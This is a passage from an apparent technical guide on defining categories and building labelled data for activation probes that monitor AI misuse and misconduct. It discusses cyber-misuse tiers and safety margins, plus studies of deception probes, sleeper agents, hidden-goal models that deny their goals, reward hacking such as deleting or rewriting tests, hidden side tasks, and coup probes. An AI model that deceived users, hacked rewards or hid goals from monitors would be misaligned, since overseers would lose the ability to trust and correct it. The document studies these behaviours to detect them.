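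These comparisons have two weaknesses as evidence about the definition. Anthropic drew examples of vulnerability searches from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged, so searches the probes did not flag may be missing. A language model also determined which searches were violations and which coding sessions were purely defensive. If that model misapplied the policy in the same way as the classifiers, the results would look better than they should.

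### The safety margin

Even a classifier that sorted requests into the four tiers perfectly would block more than the top two, because Anthropic deliberately adds what it calls a safety margin, blocking some requests its policy does not rule out. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably benign, so that a request must look very clearly safe to get through.

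The margin exists because classifiers make mistakes. Some harmful requests look a little more innocent than most, and a classifier that blocks only what looks clearly harmful will miss them. People also try to get around monitors, and a wide margin makes it more likely that a request just outside the blocked range is harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It expected the false alarms to frustrate users but accepted them so that it could offer the model's other abilities to everyone.

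Suppose, as an invented example, that widening the margin blocks 12 more high-risk requests and 380 more low-risk or benign ones. If all 12 came from attackers, the change would be worthwhile as long as one missed attacker did more damage than about 32 needless blocks. But Anthropic describes high-risk work as part of a security professional's ordinary day, so some of the 12 may be legitimate. If only one high-risk request in 20 came from an attacker, the 12 would contain 0.6 attackers on average, and one missed attacker would have to do more damage than about 650 needless blocks. The change could still be worthwhile if the attack were on a hospital or a power grid. An older model also answers most of the blocked requests, so each needless block does less harm than an outright refusal.

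False positives mostly affect people whose work resembles an attack. Malware reverse engineering belongs to the benign tier, but Anthropic warned in an October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program* help page that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis by ordinary users. Programmers outside security are affected too. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after a suspension, with an added classifier that flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug*, an article on the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, describes a Fable 5.1 user who asked for access to a cloud server. The system treated the request as high-risk and sent it to Opus 4.8, although Fable itself had set up the cloud account.

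Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks with Fable 5.2, which it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026). The blogger thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that its cyber safeguards are similar to those of Opus 5.5. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cyber blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that the company says the safeguards are as robust as before. TecnoAndroid describes the 60% as a fall in unnecessary blocks, but a count of blocks doesn't show which were unnecessary. Blocks can fall because a classifier makes fewer mistakes, because the developer has narrowed the margin or because the policy permits more. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and the generation of exploits.

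Developers should keep the margin separate from the definition. A developer can make a classifier block some harmless requests either by lowering the threshold or by labelling those requests as harmful in the training data. Lowering the threshold leaves the labels as a record of what people think of each request, and the developer can narrow the margin later by changing one number. If the developer alters the labels instead, the probe learns the wider category as if it were the policy, and narrowing it means relabelling and retraining. A tester who used the altered labels would also count needless blocks as correct.

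### Six requests about copying data

Mass data exfiltration looks like one of the simpler cyber categories. In everyday terms, it means copying a large amount of data out of a system that belongs to someone else. A first attempt at a definition might be:

> Flag an exchange if the model helps someone copy a large amount of data from an organisation's systems to a destination outside them.

Here are six invented requests to test it on. Assume that the model answers each one in full.

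1. An administrator wants a script that copies her company's file server to rented cloud storage every night.
2. A security tester says that a bank has hired his firm, and asks for a tool that copies the customer database to the firm's server without setting off the bank's alarms.
3. A student asks how the attackers in the 2017 Equifax breach got so much data out of the company.
4. A salesman who leaves his job on Friday asks how to copy the client list to his personal drive.
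5. An analyst wants to send invented customer records to an outside server that she controls, to check that her company's alarm goes off.
6. Someone asks, without explanation, for a script that reads every row of a database table and sends it to a web address.

The first draft wrongly flags the routine backup and the analyst's test with invented records. It probably misses the salesman, because a client list can be a small file, even though losing it might hurt the company badly. Both errors come from measuring harm by the quantity of data and treating any outside destination as suspicious.

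Anthropic's wording for the prohibited tier is better. It refers to stolen data, and to devices outside the control of the data's owner, whether the data goes straight to the attacker or through a cloud service. A second draft can borrow both ideas:

> Flag an exchange if the model helps someone move data out of its owner's control without the owner's permission.

The second draft handles the backup correctly, because the company chose the cloud storage and controls the account. It also handles the analyst's test correctly, because no real customer's data leaves the company. The draft is about right as a description of the wrong itself. But labellers can't apply it to the tester, the salesman or the unexplained script, because they don't know whether the bank really hired the firm, whether the salesman's contract lets him keep his contacts, or who owns the web address. They would have to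 guess, and the probe would be trained on their guesses.

A third draft has to rely on what an exchange can contain:

> Judge the prompt and the response together. Flag the exchange if the response gives code, commands or steps that someone could use to move a whole database, or records about many people, out of the owner's control, and something in the exchange indicates that the owner has not agreed. Indications include a statement that the data is stolen, use of another person's password, and a wish to hide the transfer from the owner. Do not flag backups, tests with invented data, help with detecting theft, or general accounts of past breaches. If there is an indication but the user claims to have permission, label the exchange "unclear" and send it to a specialist. If there is no indication, label it "harmless".

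This draft contains all the parts of a definition described earlier, and it gives labellers something they can look for. The three drafts treat the six requests as follows:

| Request | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Bank test | Flag | Depends on the contract | Unclear |
| Equifax question | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Client list | Pass if the file is small | Depends on the employer | Pass, but labellers may disagree |
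| Invented records | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Unexplained script | Flag | Depends on who owns the address | Pass |

The definition needs one more change to catch the salesman, because nothing he writes shows that his employer objects, although most people would suspect it. The developer could add "copying an employer's records to personal storage" to the list of indications. That would flag him, but it would also flag an employee whose manager has told her to work from her own laptop over the weekend. Her case becomes "unclear" if she mentions the manager, but if she doesn't think to, the monitor will wrongly flag her, and no labeller could have avoided that mistake.

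The Equifax question passes all three drafts only because we assume the answer is a general account. If the student then asked for a working copy of the attackers' tools, the subject would be the same, but the act and the level of detail would differ, and the exclusion for past breaches should no longer apply.

### Intent and authorisation

Rewording the definition can't solve the problem of the unexplained script. Suppose 10,000 people send exactly that request in otherwise identical conversations, and ten of them are thieves. A probe's score depends only on the text, so every request gets essentially the same score. The developer can flag all 10,000 requests, which catches the ten thieves and stops 9,990 other people, or flag none and miss all ten. More training examples, a different layer or a larger classifier would not help, because the information that separates the two groups is not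 in the input.

Real conversations sometimes contain evidence of whether a request is legitimate. A user may mention a stolen password, or an agent may find that the database belongs to a company with no connection to its user. Labelling the whole exchange, including the commands an agent runs, captures more of this evidence than labelling the prompt alone. But the evidence may still be missing, because a person who wants help with a theft has good reason to hide it, and an honest programmer often doesn't mention reassuring details that seem obvious.

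Claims of authorisation have the same weakness. If the definition exempts anyone who claims to be a hired tester, a criminal can simply lie. If it ignores such claims, it covers every real tester as well as criminals. Leaving the decision to the monitored model isn't reliable either. In its tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

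A developer can instead establish some of these facts before the conversation starts, as Anthropic does when it vets users for verified access. Its earlier programme had a single level of access. It lifted blocks on dual-use work but never on prohibited uses, including mass data exfiltration. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, in the version updated on 6 October 2026, has three levels:

- Defense Access covers malware analysis, incident response and the validation of vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply as well as organisations.
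- Red Team Access covers authorised penetration testing and the development of exploits. It is open only to organisations, with up to 75 approved users each.
- Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

Anthropic prohibits some acts at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. It also prohibits any request that states a malicious intent, at any level. Its published list of prohibited acts does not name data exfiltration, but the list isn't exhaustive, so we can't tell from it whether the tester at the bank would get his tool.

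To see what verification adds, suppose 1,000 people send the tester's request, of whom 950 are honest and 50 are lying. A monitor that blocks them all stops 950 legitimate jobs. Now suppose 800 of the honest testers and two of the criminals have verified accounts, and the monitor lets verified accounts through. It then blocks 150 honest people and 48 criminals. Needless blocks fall by 84%, but the monitor misses two criminals. The classifier gives every request the same score as before, so the whole improvement comes from information about the account.

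Verification still leaves out many legitimate researchers. Independent bug hunters can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access, however good their record. A small testing firm without recognised credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic may also turn down organisations because of the legal environment they operate in, or because they mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Applicants for Red Team Access were meant to get an answer within two weeks, but high demand had made the wait longer. Even after approval, the classifiers may block work that a user's access level allows.

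Approval also applies to a whole account, so it doesn't show that a particular job is authorised. A company's internal testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance, but the classifier can't check this when a request arrives. An approved tester could still use the model against a system that nobody has asked them to test. Anthropic therefore requires most participants to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse afterwards, and it reserves the right to withdraw access.

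## Defining misconduct by the model itself

Misconduct on a model's own initiative is harder to define than compliance with a request for attack code, because the text often lacks the fact that determines whether the model misbehaved. With attack code, a labeller can read both the request and the response. But suppose a coding agent tells its user that all the tests pass when two have failed. That is deception if the agent had seen the failures and a mistake if it hadn't. Deleting a directory of old files may exceed the agent's authorisation, depending on what the user allowed. Rewriting a failing test so that it passes may be reward hacking, depending on what the person who set the task wanted.

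### Deception and what the model believes

A candidate definition of deception, close to the one that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) use in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, might read:

> Flag an exchange if the model tries to make someone believe something the model believes is false, in order to bring about some outcome.

The coding agent fits this definition if it saw the two failures and hid them so that the user would accept the work. A model that bluffs against its user in poker also fits, although the user asked for the game and the bluff wrongs nobody. The developer could add an exception for games and fiction, but much of the data researchers use to study deception is itself a kind of fiction.

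Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested probes for this category in *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025). They trained the probes on paired instructions to be honest or deceptive. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a paper on probes for truth, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception that they had not seen in training. In one test, a simulation of insider trading, the model plays a trading bot and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information, which gives it an opportunity to lie.

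Chughtai then joined Smith and Nanda, also at Google DeepMind, in questioning whether tests like this one measure strategic deception. An AUROC is only as reliable as the labels used to compute it, and Smith and colleagues argue, for three reasons, that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice has probably learned a similar reflex. The defection that Anthropic's researchers detected with a probe in a sleeper agent may also be a reflex. To tell a reflex from a strategy, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour adapts, for example whether the dog gives up when its owner looks sceptical.

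Role-play is the second reason. In one prompt from MASK, a test of honesty, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding documents beneath the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, which would count as dishonest under MASK. It also described its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

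Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to persuade the model otherwise. By contrast, a follow-up message telling the model to stop role-playing almost always ended the MASK personas. If the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's beliefs about itself, "I am Qwen" was a sincere error, and a researcher who labelled it a lie would train the probe on a mislabelled example.

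All three depend on what it means for a model to believe something. Smith and colleagues treat a model as having a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. The actions of humans and animals often reveal a false statement. A chatbot only produces text, so when it contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement should count as its belief. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying agents, whose actions can contradict what they say.

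How much this matters depends on what the probe is for. A company that runs a trading bot wants to know about false denials whether or not the bot is "really" deceiving anyone, and Smith and colleagues accept that a detector for false denials could be useful. Their criticism applies fully to the claim that a probe would catch a capable model hiding its own goals. They argue that nobody can currently show that such a probe would work, though they don't predict that it would fail.

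### Replacing deception with knowing falsehood

One reply is to give up on intent. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, train probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false. They accept any one of three kinds of evidence for a belief:

- The conversation contains clear evidence, such as a tool result that contradicts what the model then says.
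- The model gives one answer under neutral conditions and the opposite answer under some pressure that its training makes it likely to yield to.
- The model's training could only have succeeded if it had absorbed the fact in question.

The first kind is the easiest to label because the transcript contains all the evidence needed. Hollinsworth and colleagues built their training set almost entirely from such cases and from well-known facts. It has 163,016 transcripts, and they estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

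They then tested the probes on lies that no reader could identify from the transcript, using eight fine-tuned models that each had a hidden goal and denied having it. They compared each model's denials of its real goal with its honest denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the models, a little above 0.8 for two, and 0.63 for the last. That is impressive for probes trained on a different kind of falsehood, especially as Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in this setting. But a much simpler measure did about as well. When the model was asked whether it had been truthful, its relative preference for answering "No" or "Yes" gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

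The remaining failures are hard to interpret. One model steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with free users. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may not "believe" that it has the goal. The probe would then be right not to flag those denials, but if the persona does believe it, the probe missed nearly every lie. They have better evidence for the model with an AUROC of 0.63, because its score rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. Still, researchers who explain a low score by saying that the model lacked the belief need an independent way to check.

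Smith and colleagues had considered this reply before Hollinsworth and colleagues tried it. They expected falsehoods to be easier to elicit than deception but thought the doubts about reflexes, role-play and changing beliefs would still apply. The doubt about changing beliefs applies to the neutral-conditions test, in which Hollinsworth and colleagues took quiz questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then used a hint to make it switch. A model that sees what looks like an answer key might sincerely change its mind. They avoid part of this problem by asking the model afterwards whether it would have given the same answer without help, since a model that switched because of the hint can't truthfully say yes.

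Dropping intent also leaves out any deception that contains no false statement. For example, an agent that reports the 48 tests that passed but omits the two that failed has said nothing false. *AgentDecept* (2026) has separate categories for falsification, concealment and equivocation. Its falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979 but detected only 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false positive rate, and 18.9% at 1%. A combined detector for all three categories detected 35.9% at 2%, but most of the positive examples were falsifications, so this result is little evidence of how well it detects concealment or equivocation. The deceptive runs came from Gemini, while the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the transcripts, so the probe was not detecting Gemini's own beliefs.

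A developer could also split deception into types. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes. The best single probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108. The developer would need to know in advance which types to expect.

Other follow-up papers disagree about why deception probes fail on new data. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, attributes the failures to narrow training examples. With more varied writing styles in training, the probes reached mean AUROCs of about 0.98 on styles they hadn't seen. *The Truth Was Never Gone* attributes the failures to the labels. If the true answer is also the one the instructions call for in every training example, the labels for "true" and "what the instructions call for" are identical, and training on either gives the same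 probe. On prompts that demand a lie, the two labels are exactly opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1. A probe that scores 0.3 as a truth detector on those prompts scores 0.7 as a detector of the prescribed answer. More training data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two labels would still match in every example.

### Overstepping authorisation and what the user permitted

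For agents that act on a user's behalf, a developer might start with:

> Flag an exchange if the agent does something that its user did not ask for.

If misconduct means taking any action the user didn't request, it includes rescheduling a meeting, as requested, and also forwarding the list of attendees to an outside address. It also includes backing up a file before fixing a bug in it. Almost any task involves steps that the user didn't mention, and an agent would be of little use if the user had to request each one.

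Changing "did not ask for" to "did not permit" brings the definition closer to its purpose, but users rarely list what they permit. If the agent upgrades a software library while fixing the bug, one user will be grateful and another will have to repair what the upgrade broke. Labellers who see only the conversation would have to guess whether the user would have permitted the upgrade.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on agents that had an ordinary main task and, in some runs, a hidden side task that the user had not asked for. After every tool call, they inserted a question about the agent's conduct and compared the probe's score for the answer "No" with its score for "Yes". In the SHADE-Arena environments, they could ask whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. In BashArena, the runs were long and such general questions produced false positives, so they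 asked specifically about a hidden side task.

With those questions, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, slightly above the best language-model monitors that read only the agent's actions (0.977 and 0.976). The difference was larger at a 1% false positive rate, where the best probe on the biggest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model.

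A language model marked the first step that served the side task, and that step and all later ones counted as "bad steps", including any that served only the main task. The label therefore means that the side task has begun, not that the step itself exceeded the agent's authority. The researchers had also instructed the agents to do the side tasks. An agent that conceals a second assignment from its user is worth catching, but detecting one doesn't show that a probe can recognise an agent that, on its own initiative, interprets a vague permission too broadly.

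### Reward hacking and what the designer meant

A short definition of reward hacking could be:

> Flag a run if the model raises its score by a method that the task's designer did not intend.

An agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the code meets this definition, but so does one that solves a sorting problem correctly with a faster method than the designer had thought of. The designer intended a result and didn't care how the agent reached it, except that some methods would have been obviously unacceptable if anyone had thought to list them.

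*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) labels activations by the model that produced them rather than defining individual hacks. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They trained the "hack" version on a published collection of answers that exploit flawed scoring rules, and the "control" version on ordinary instructions and answers. They labelled all activations from the hack version positive and all activations from the control version negative. They then used a sparse autoencoder to represent each activation as a small number of active features, and fitted logistic regression to the result. To classify a response, they averaged the scores over its tokens and the last four layers and applied a threshold of 0.5.

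Labelling each response by the model that produced it takes little effort and requires no judgement about any particular answer. But a model trained to exploit scoring rules may still answer some questions honestly. The two versions of the model also learned from different text, so their responses may differ in style or subject as well as in honesty. A probe could separate them perfectly by detecting any of these differences.

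Wilhelm and colleagues trained further versions on mixtures containing 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. The probe's average score generally rose with the share of hacking examples, though less clearly for Qwen at the higher shares. It would also rise if the probe were detecting exposure to the hacking data. For a more informative check, they asked GPT-4o to judge whether each answer gamed the scoring rule, then compared its verdicts with the probe's using the F1 score, which is 1 only if the two agree completely. Agreement was complete for the control versions. For the others, F1 ranged from 0.760 for the Llama model with 5% hacking data to 0.961 for the Llama model trained only on hacking examples. So the probe does track something about the answers, as GPT-4o judges them, but it is least reliable for a model with only a slight tendency to cheat, which is arguably the most realistic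 case.

### Acts, outcomes and permissions

Developers can avoid some of these questions by defining misconduct in terms of something they can check. An act rule lists forbidden actions. An outcome rule uses an environment instrumented to record what the agent caused. A permission rule compares the agent's conduct with explicit instructions.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program and adds, "Don't edit the tests unless I ask." The act rule flags any change to a test file, the outcome rule flags code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden tests, and the permission rule flags any breach of the user's instruction.

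| What the agent does | Act | Outcome | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the failing test; the hidden tests still fail | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Deletes one failing test, but another visible test still fails | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| Corrects a faulty test at the user's request; the code is right | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Writes code that recognises the visible test inputs and prints the expected answers | Pass | Flag | Pass |
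| Writes honest code with a bug that only the hidden tests reveal | Pass | Flag | Pass |
| Fixes the code, but posts it on a public website to get advice | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The last row is a problem for all three rules, since nobody thought to list the action, test for it or forbid it.

Rules that define misconduct by the act itself are easy to apply consistently. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) set such a rule before its analysis. A run counts as reward hacking if the agent hard-codes an answer or modifies the test files, even if the solution is correct. Choosing how broadly to describe the act is harder. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a coding agent, treats any download from a code-hosting site only as a reason to look closer, because many such downloads are legitimate. It counts a download as a hack if the agent fetched the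 published fix for the bug it was meant to repair. This narrower rule flags fewer legitimate downloads but misses an agent that finds the same fix somewhere else.

Outcome rules can catch methods that nobody listed, but they miss failed attempts. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects a monitor. They had Qwen3-8B solve programming-contest problems and labelled the same runs in two ways. Under the act label, a run was positive if the final files showed hard-coded answers, tampering with tests or similar shortcuts. The outcome label also required the shortcut to pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones.

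Where the agent could edit the tests, the training data contained 11,003 shortcuts, but only 294 met the outcome label, so the label marked more than 97% of them as acceptable. Activation monitors trained on the outcome label had AUROCs of 0.133 to 0.650 at telling shortcuts from other runs on the same problem. Most of these monitors had AUROCs below 0.5, meaning they tended to score shortcuts lower than honest work. Monitors trained on the act label had AUROCs of 0.962 to 0.998. Where the agent could not edit the tests, most shortcuts met both labels, and the choice of label made much less difference.

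Knowing what a model did also doesn't establish why it did it. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses AgentDojo, a simulated environment that plants hostile instructions in the results of an agent's tools and records whether the agent carries them out. The labels are unusually reliable because they describe actions the agent took. But Gao warns that a probe's success at predicting them is not evidence of hidden intent. A probe could also succeed by detecting the planted text, as Fomin, David and LeVi suggest in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*.

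Some researchers require both an act and an outcome. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) confirms a hack only if the code contains one of three known tricks, passes a lenient evaluator and fails a strict one. Both conditions matter because the code might contain a trick that never ran, and the strict evaluator might reject code for unrelated reasons. This approach would not count the corrected test or the honest bug in the table above as hacks, but it would also miss the failed attempt and any new trick.

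Permission rules come closest to capturing what makes an action wrong, but they rely on people writing instructions that match their intentions. The agents in the study by Jiang and colleagues were told to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". When the tests were locked, the agents were also told that recognising the example inputs would count as success. These agents did nothing wrong under the literal wording of their instructions. When the researchers removed that permission, shortcuts on the locked tests fell from 22% of runs to 0.9%. When they removed only "by any means necessary" from the other prompt, which still let the agent rewrite both files, the rate was 19.5%, compared with 16.3% under the original wording. Permission to edit the tests was presumably not meant to cover making them useless, but a rule that follows the literal wording would allow it.

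Jiang and colleagues also applied their monitors, without retraining, to the locked-test runs from which they had removed the permission. At a threshold set for 1% false positives on the original test data, the monitors flagged 70% to 87% of the shortcuts and at most 0.4% of the honest runs. These figures are rough because there were only 37 shortcuts, but they suggest that a probe trained on an act can detect it whether or not the user allowed it. A developer could therefore use the probe to detect the act and a separate check of the user's instructions to determine whether it was allowed, much as Anthropic vets accounts to decide who may run penetration tests.

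## Turning the definition into labelled examples

After defining a category, a developer needs examples that fit the definition and examples that don't. Developers usually start by collecting or generating harmful examples, then add ordinary traffic and hard negatives, label everything, audit the labels, and finally set some sources aside for testing. A mistake at any step can make the probe detect a different category from the one defined.

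### What each kind of example teaches

Kramár and colleagues trained their cyber probes for Gemini on five kinds of prompt, and each kind fixes a different part of the boundary:

| Examples | Origin | What they teach |
|---|---|---|
| Short attack prompts | Cybersecurity experts chose and labelled them | Which requests belong to the category |
| Short hard negatives | Cybersecurity experts chose and labelled them | Security vocabulary isn't enough for an alarm |
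| Multi-turn attacks | Synthetic conversations that start out harmless or ambiguous and turn malicious | A harmless opening doesn't settle the matter |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Synthetic conversations built by joining single-turn ones | A long conversation about security can stay harmless |
| Ordinary traffic | Coding and chat prompts from one Google product, plus data from Gemini's own training | Most prompts have nothing to do with the category |

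A small example shows why the hard negatives matter. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first rises with security content, and the second rises with requests for help in an attack. Attack prompts give (1, 1) and ordinary prompts give (0, 0). Either number alone separates these two groups, so logistic regression weights them equally. A question about a past breach gives (1, 0), which lands on the boundary with an output of 0.5. If the developer adds such questions to the training data as harmless examples, the first number alone no longer separates the groups, and training moves nearly all the weight to the second.

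If the training set contains only attacks and security questions, nothing in it determines how the probe scores ordinary traffic, such as a request for a recipe or for help tidying a spreadsheet. Such prompts make up almost all real traffic, so even a small false-positive rate on them would produce far more false alarms than true ones.

The multi-turn examples also need to include both attacks and harmless conversations. If every long conversation in the training data were an attack, the probe could use length as a clue. Kramár and colleagues cut their cyber and multi-turn data heavily to balance the final mixture, and they list 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts and only 41 multi-turn attacks in it. They give no count for the hard negatives. In testing, their selected probe missed about 26% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 9% of short ones. The shortage of examples may be part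 of the reason, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wasn't trained on these examples, also missed a larger share of multi-turn attacks than of short ones.

For a monitor that reads responses, a developer can build even closer hard negatives by pairing one prompt with two replies. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) does this in most of the test data for a category of harmful replies. In each pair, one reply could plausibly injure a person who followed it and the other could not. Both replies share a topic, so a probe that detects only the topic does no better than chance.

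The choice of harmless examples also determines what a false positive rate measures. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set a threshold that flagged 1% of chat unrelated to deception, and their probe then caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The 1% doesn't measure how often the probe would flag an honest trader who had been tempted to lie. The researchers judged the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

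### Generating examples from a constitution

Experts are expensive and real attacks are scarce, so developers often have a language model write the examples from the entries of a constitution. The examples don't need to be labelled separately, because the developer knows which entry each one was meant to illustrate. But the model may not write what was intended. An exchange meant to show a harmless chemistry lesson can drift into harmful detail, and it will still be labelled "harmless" unless somebody checks.

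Checkervarty measured how many generated conversations a probe needs. Four language models wrote training data for three categories: high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Training sets ranged from 10 to 590 conversations. On the largest model tested, probes for the first two categories came within a few hundredths of their 590-conversation AUROC when trained on only 80. Cutting the instruction data to 80 conversations lowered AUROC by up to 0.21.

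The difference came mainly from how varied the category was. A probe needed roughly the same number of examples to learn each kind of conversation, whatever its category. But training on examples of one high-stakes situation also helped the probe detect the others. Training on examples of one way to ignore an instruction, such as refusing without reason, helped it much less to detect another, such as contradicting a document the user had supplied.

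A developer can estimate this before collecting any real traffic. Divide the generated data into K kinds, train a probe on each kind, and measure its average AUROC, T, on the others. Checkervarty's rule of thumb for how many times more data the mixed set needs than a single kind is:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

If T is 1, what is learned from any one kind transfers fully to the others, and R is 1. If T is 0.5, nothing transfers and R equals K. For a cyber category with five kinds of request and a T of 0.85, R is 1 + 2 × 4 × 0.15, or 2.2. If a single kind needs 10 examples to achieve half of the improvement that more data can bring, the whole mixture needs about 22. With a T of 0.98, it would need about 12. The rule came within a factor of two of the measured value in 12 of 14 test sets with real examples, but in only 8 of 13 with generated ones, so it is only a rough guide to how many examples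 to budget for.

Generating more synthetic data does not make up for a lack of realism. When Checkervarty trained probes on real examples of the kind they would be tested on, AUROCs reached 0.99 or higher. With generated examples of the same kind, AUROCs levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. Showing a language model some real samples and having it write new instructions for the generator raised the AUROC by as much as 0.23 on some test sets. A developer with only a few dozen real cases may therefore benefit more from using them to guide the generator than from training the probe on them.

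Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic trained their CBRN probe on about a quarter of their synthetic exchanges because using more did not improve it. They suggest that data closer to production traffic, or synthetic examples aimed at the decision boundary, might help. Their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, and better hard negatives should reduce such errors.

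#### Soft labels

Under the constitution, each exchange has a hard label, 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced these with soft labels, which are scores between 0 and 1 from a larger classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. The probe then learns to match the classifier's confidence.

Hard and soft labels affect training differently in borderline cases. In logistic regression, each example changes the probe's score in proportion to the label minus the probe's current output. Suppose the probe gives 0.75 to a question about handling a toxic industrial chemical. With a hard label of 1, the difference is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so training raises the score. With a soft label of 0.6, the difference is −0.15, so training lowers it. Soft labels can keep a probe from becoming certain about cases where the larger classifier is uncertain, but they also train the probe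 to reproduce that classifier's mistakes, including confident ones.

In Anthropic's tests, soft and hard labels performed similarly. One plausible reason is that the larger classifier was trained on the same kind of synthetic data, so its scores mostly agreed with the original labels. The result suggests that developers without a strong classifier to provide soft labels can use hard labels instead.

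### Examples of acts that have not happened

Some categories have no real examples. A company that wants to catch its own model planting a back door in the company's software may never have seen it happen. Even for ordinary misuse, a model trained to refuse produces few complete harmful answers. The developer therefore has to use off-policy data, which means examples that the monitored model did not produce in normal use. A person or another model writes the text, the monitored model reads it, and the developer records the activations.

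*Coup probes* (2023), a post by researchers at Redwood Research, proposed having people write examples of an AI attempting to seize power, then training a probe to separate them from normal outputs. The researchers used advice on committing theft as a stand-in, since Llama 2 7B Chat refuses to give it by default. A model without safety training wrote the advice, and GPT-4 filtered out answers that contained no such advice, leaving 43 positive examples. The negatives were 1,000 ordinary instructions and answers from the public Alpaca dataset. The probe caught all 46 theft cases in the validation set at a false positive rate of 1% (8 of 805 ordinary answers).

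This test was easy in one respect, because the negatives were ordinary requests and included no hard negatives, such as requests about preventing burglary. The positives and negatives also came from different sources, so the probe could have used differences in style to tell them apart. The researchers raised the more serious risk that a probe trained this way might learn only what a takeover attempt looks like when a human writes it.

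In 2024 Anthropic tried training data that left out the dangerous act. It was building a probe for the sleeper agent described earlier, whose trigger was the year 2024. The simplest version of the probe was the difference between the model's activations for two texts. In both, a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. This probe picked out the prompts that would lead to insecure code with an AUROC of 99.3%, although neither text mentions code or a year.

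The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%, so that result is weaker evidence for off-policy data than it looks. Safe and unsafe prompts evidently differed so much in this model's activations that even a random direction could separate them. Anthropic suspected that the difference might be so large because of how its researchers had trained the hidden habit into the model. If so, a model that developed a similar habit by itself might not show such a large difference.

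Later work has tried to find out how much it matters that the data is off-policy. The main concern, according to *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), is that a model may have different activations when it chooses to lie than when it reproduces a lie someone else wrote. The researchers therefore prompted the monitored model for a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question, and kept the pair only if a second model confirmed both. This worked for about 90% of prompts. The answers are in the model's own style, but it lied because the researchers prompted it to.

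Kirch and colleagues studied the effect on probes directly in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2026). According to Checkervarty, they found that the way training data was produced mattered much more for some behaviours than for others, and most for those defined by the intent of a response rather than its surface form. This suggests that off-policy examples are safer for a category like "gives working attack code" than for deception.

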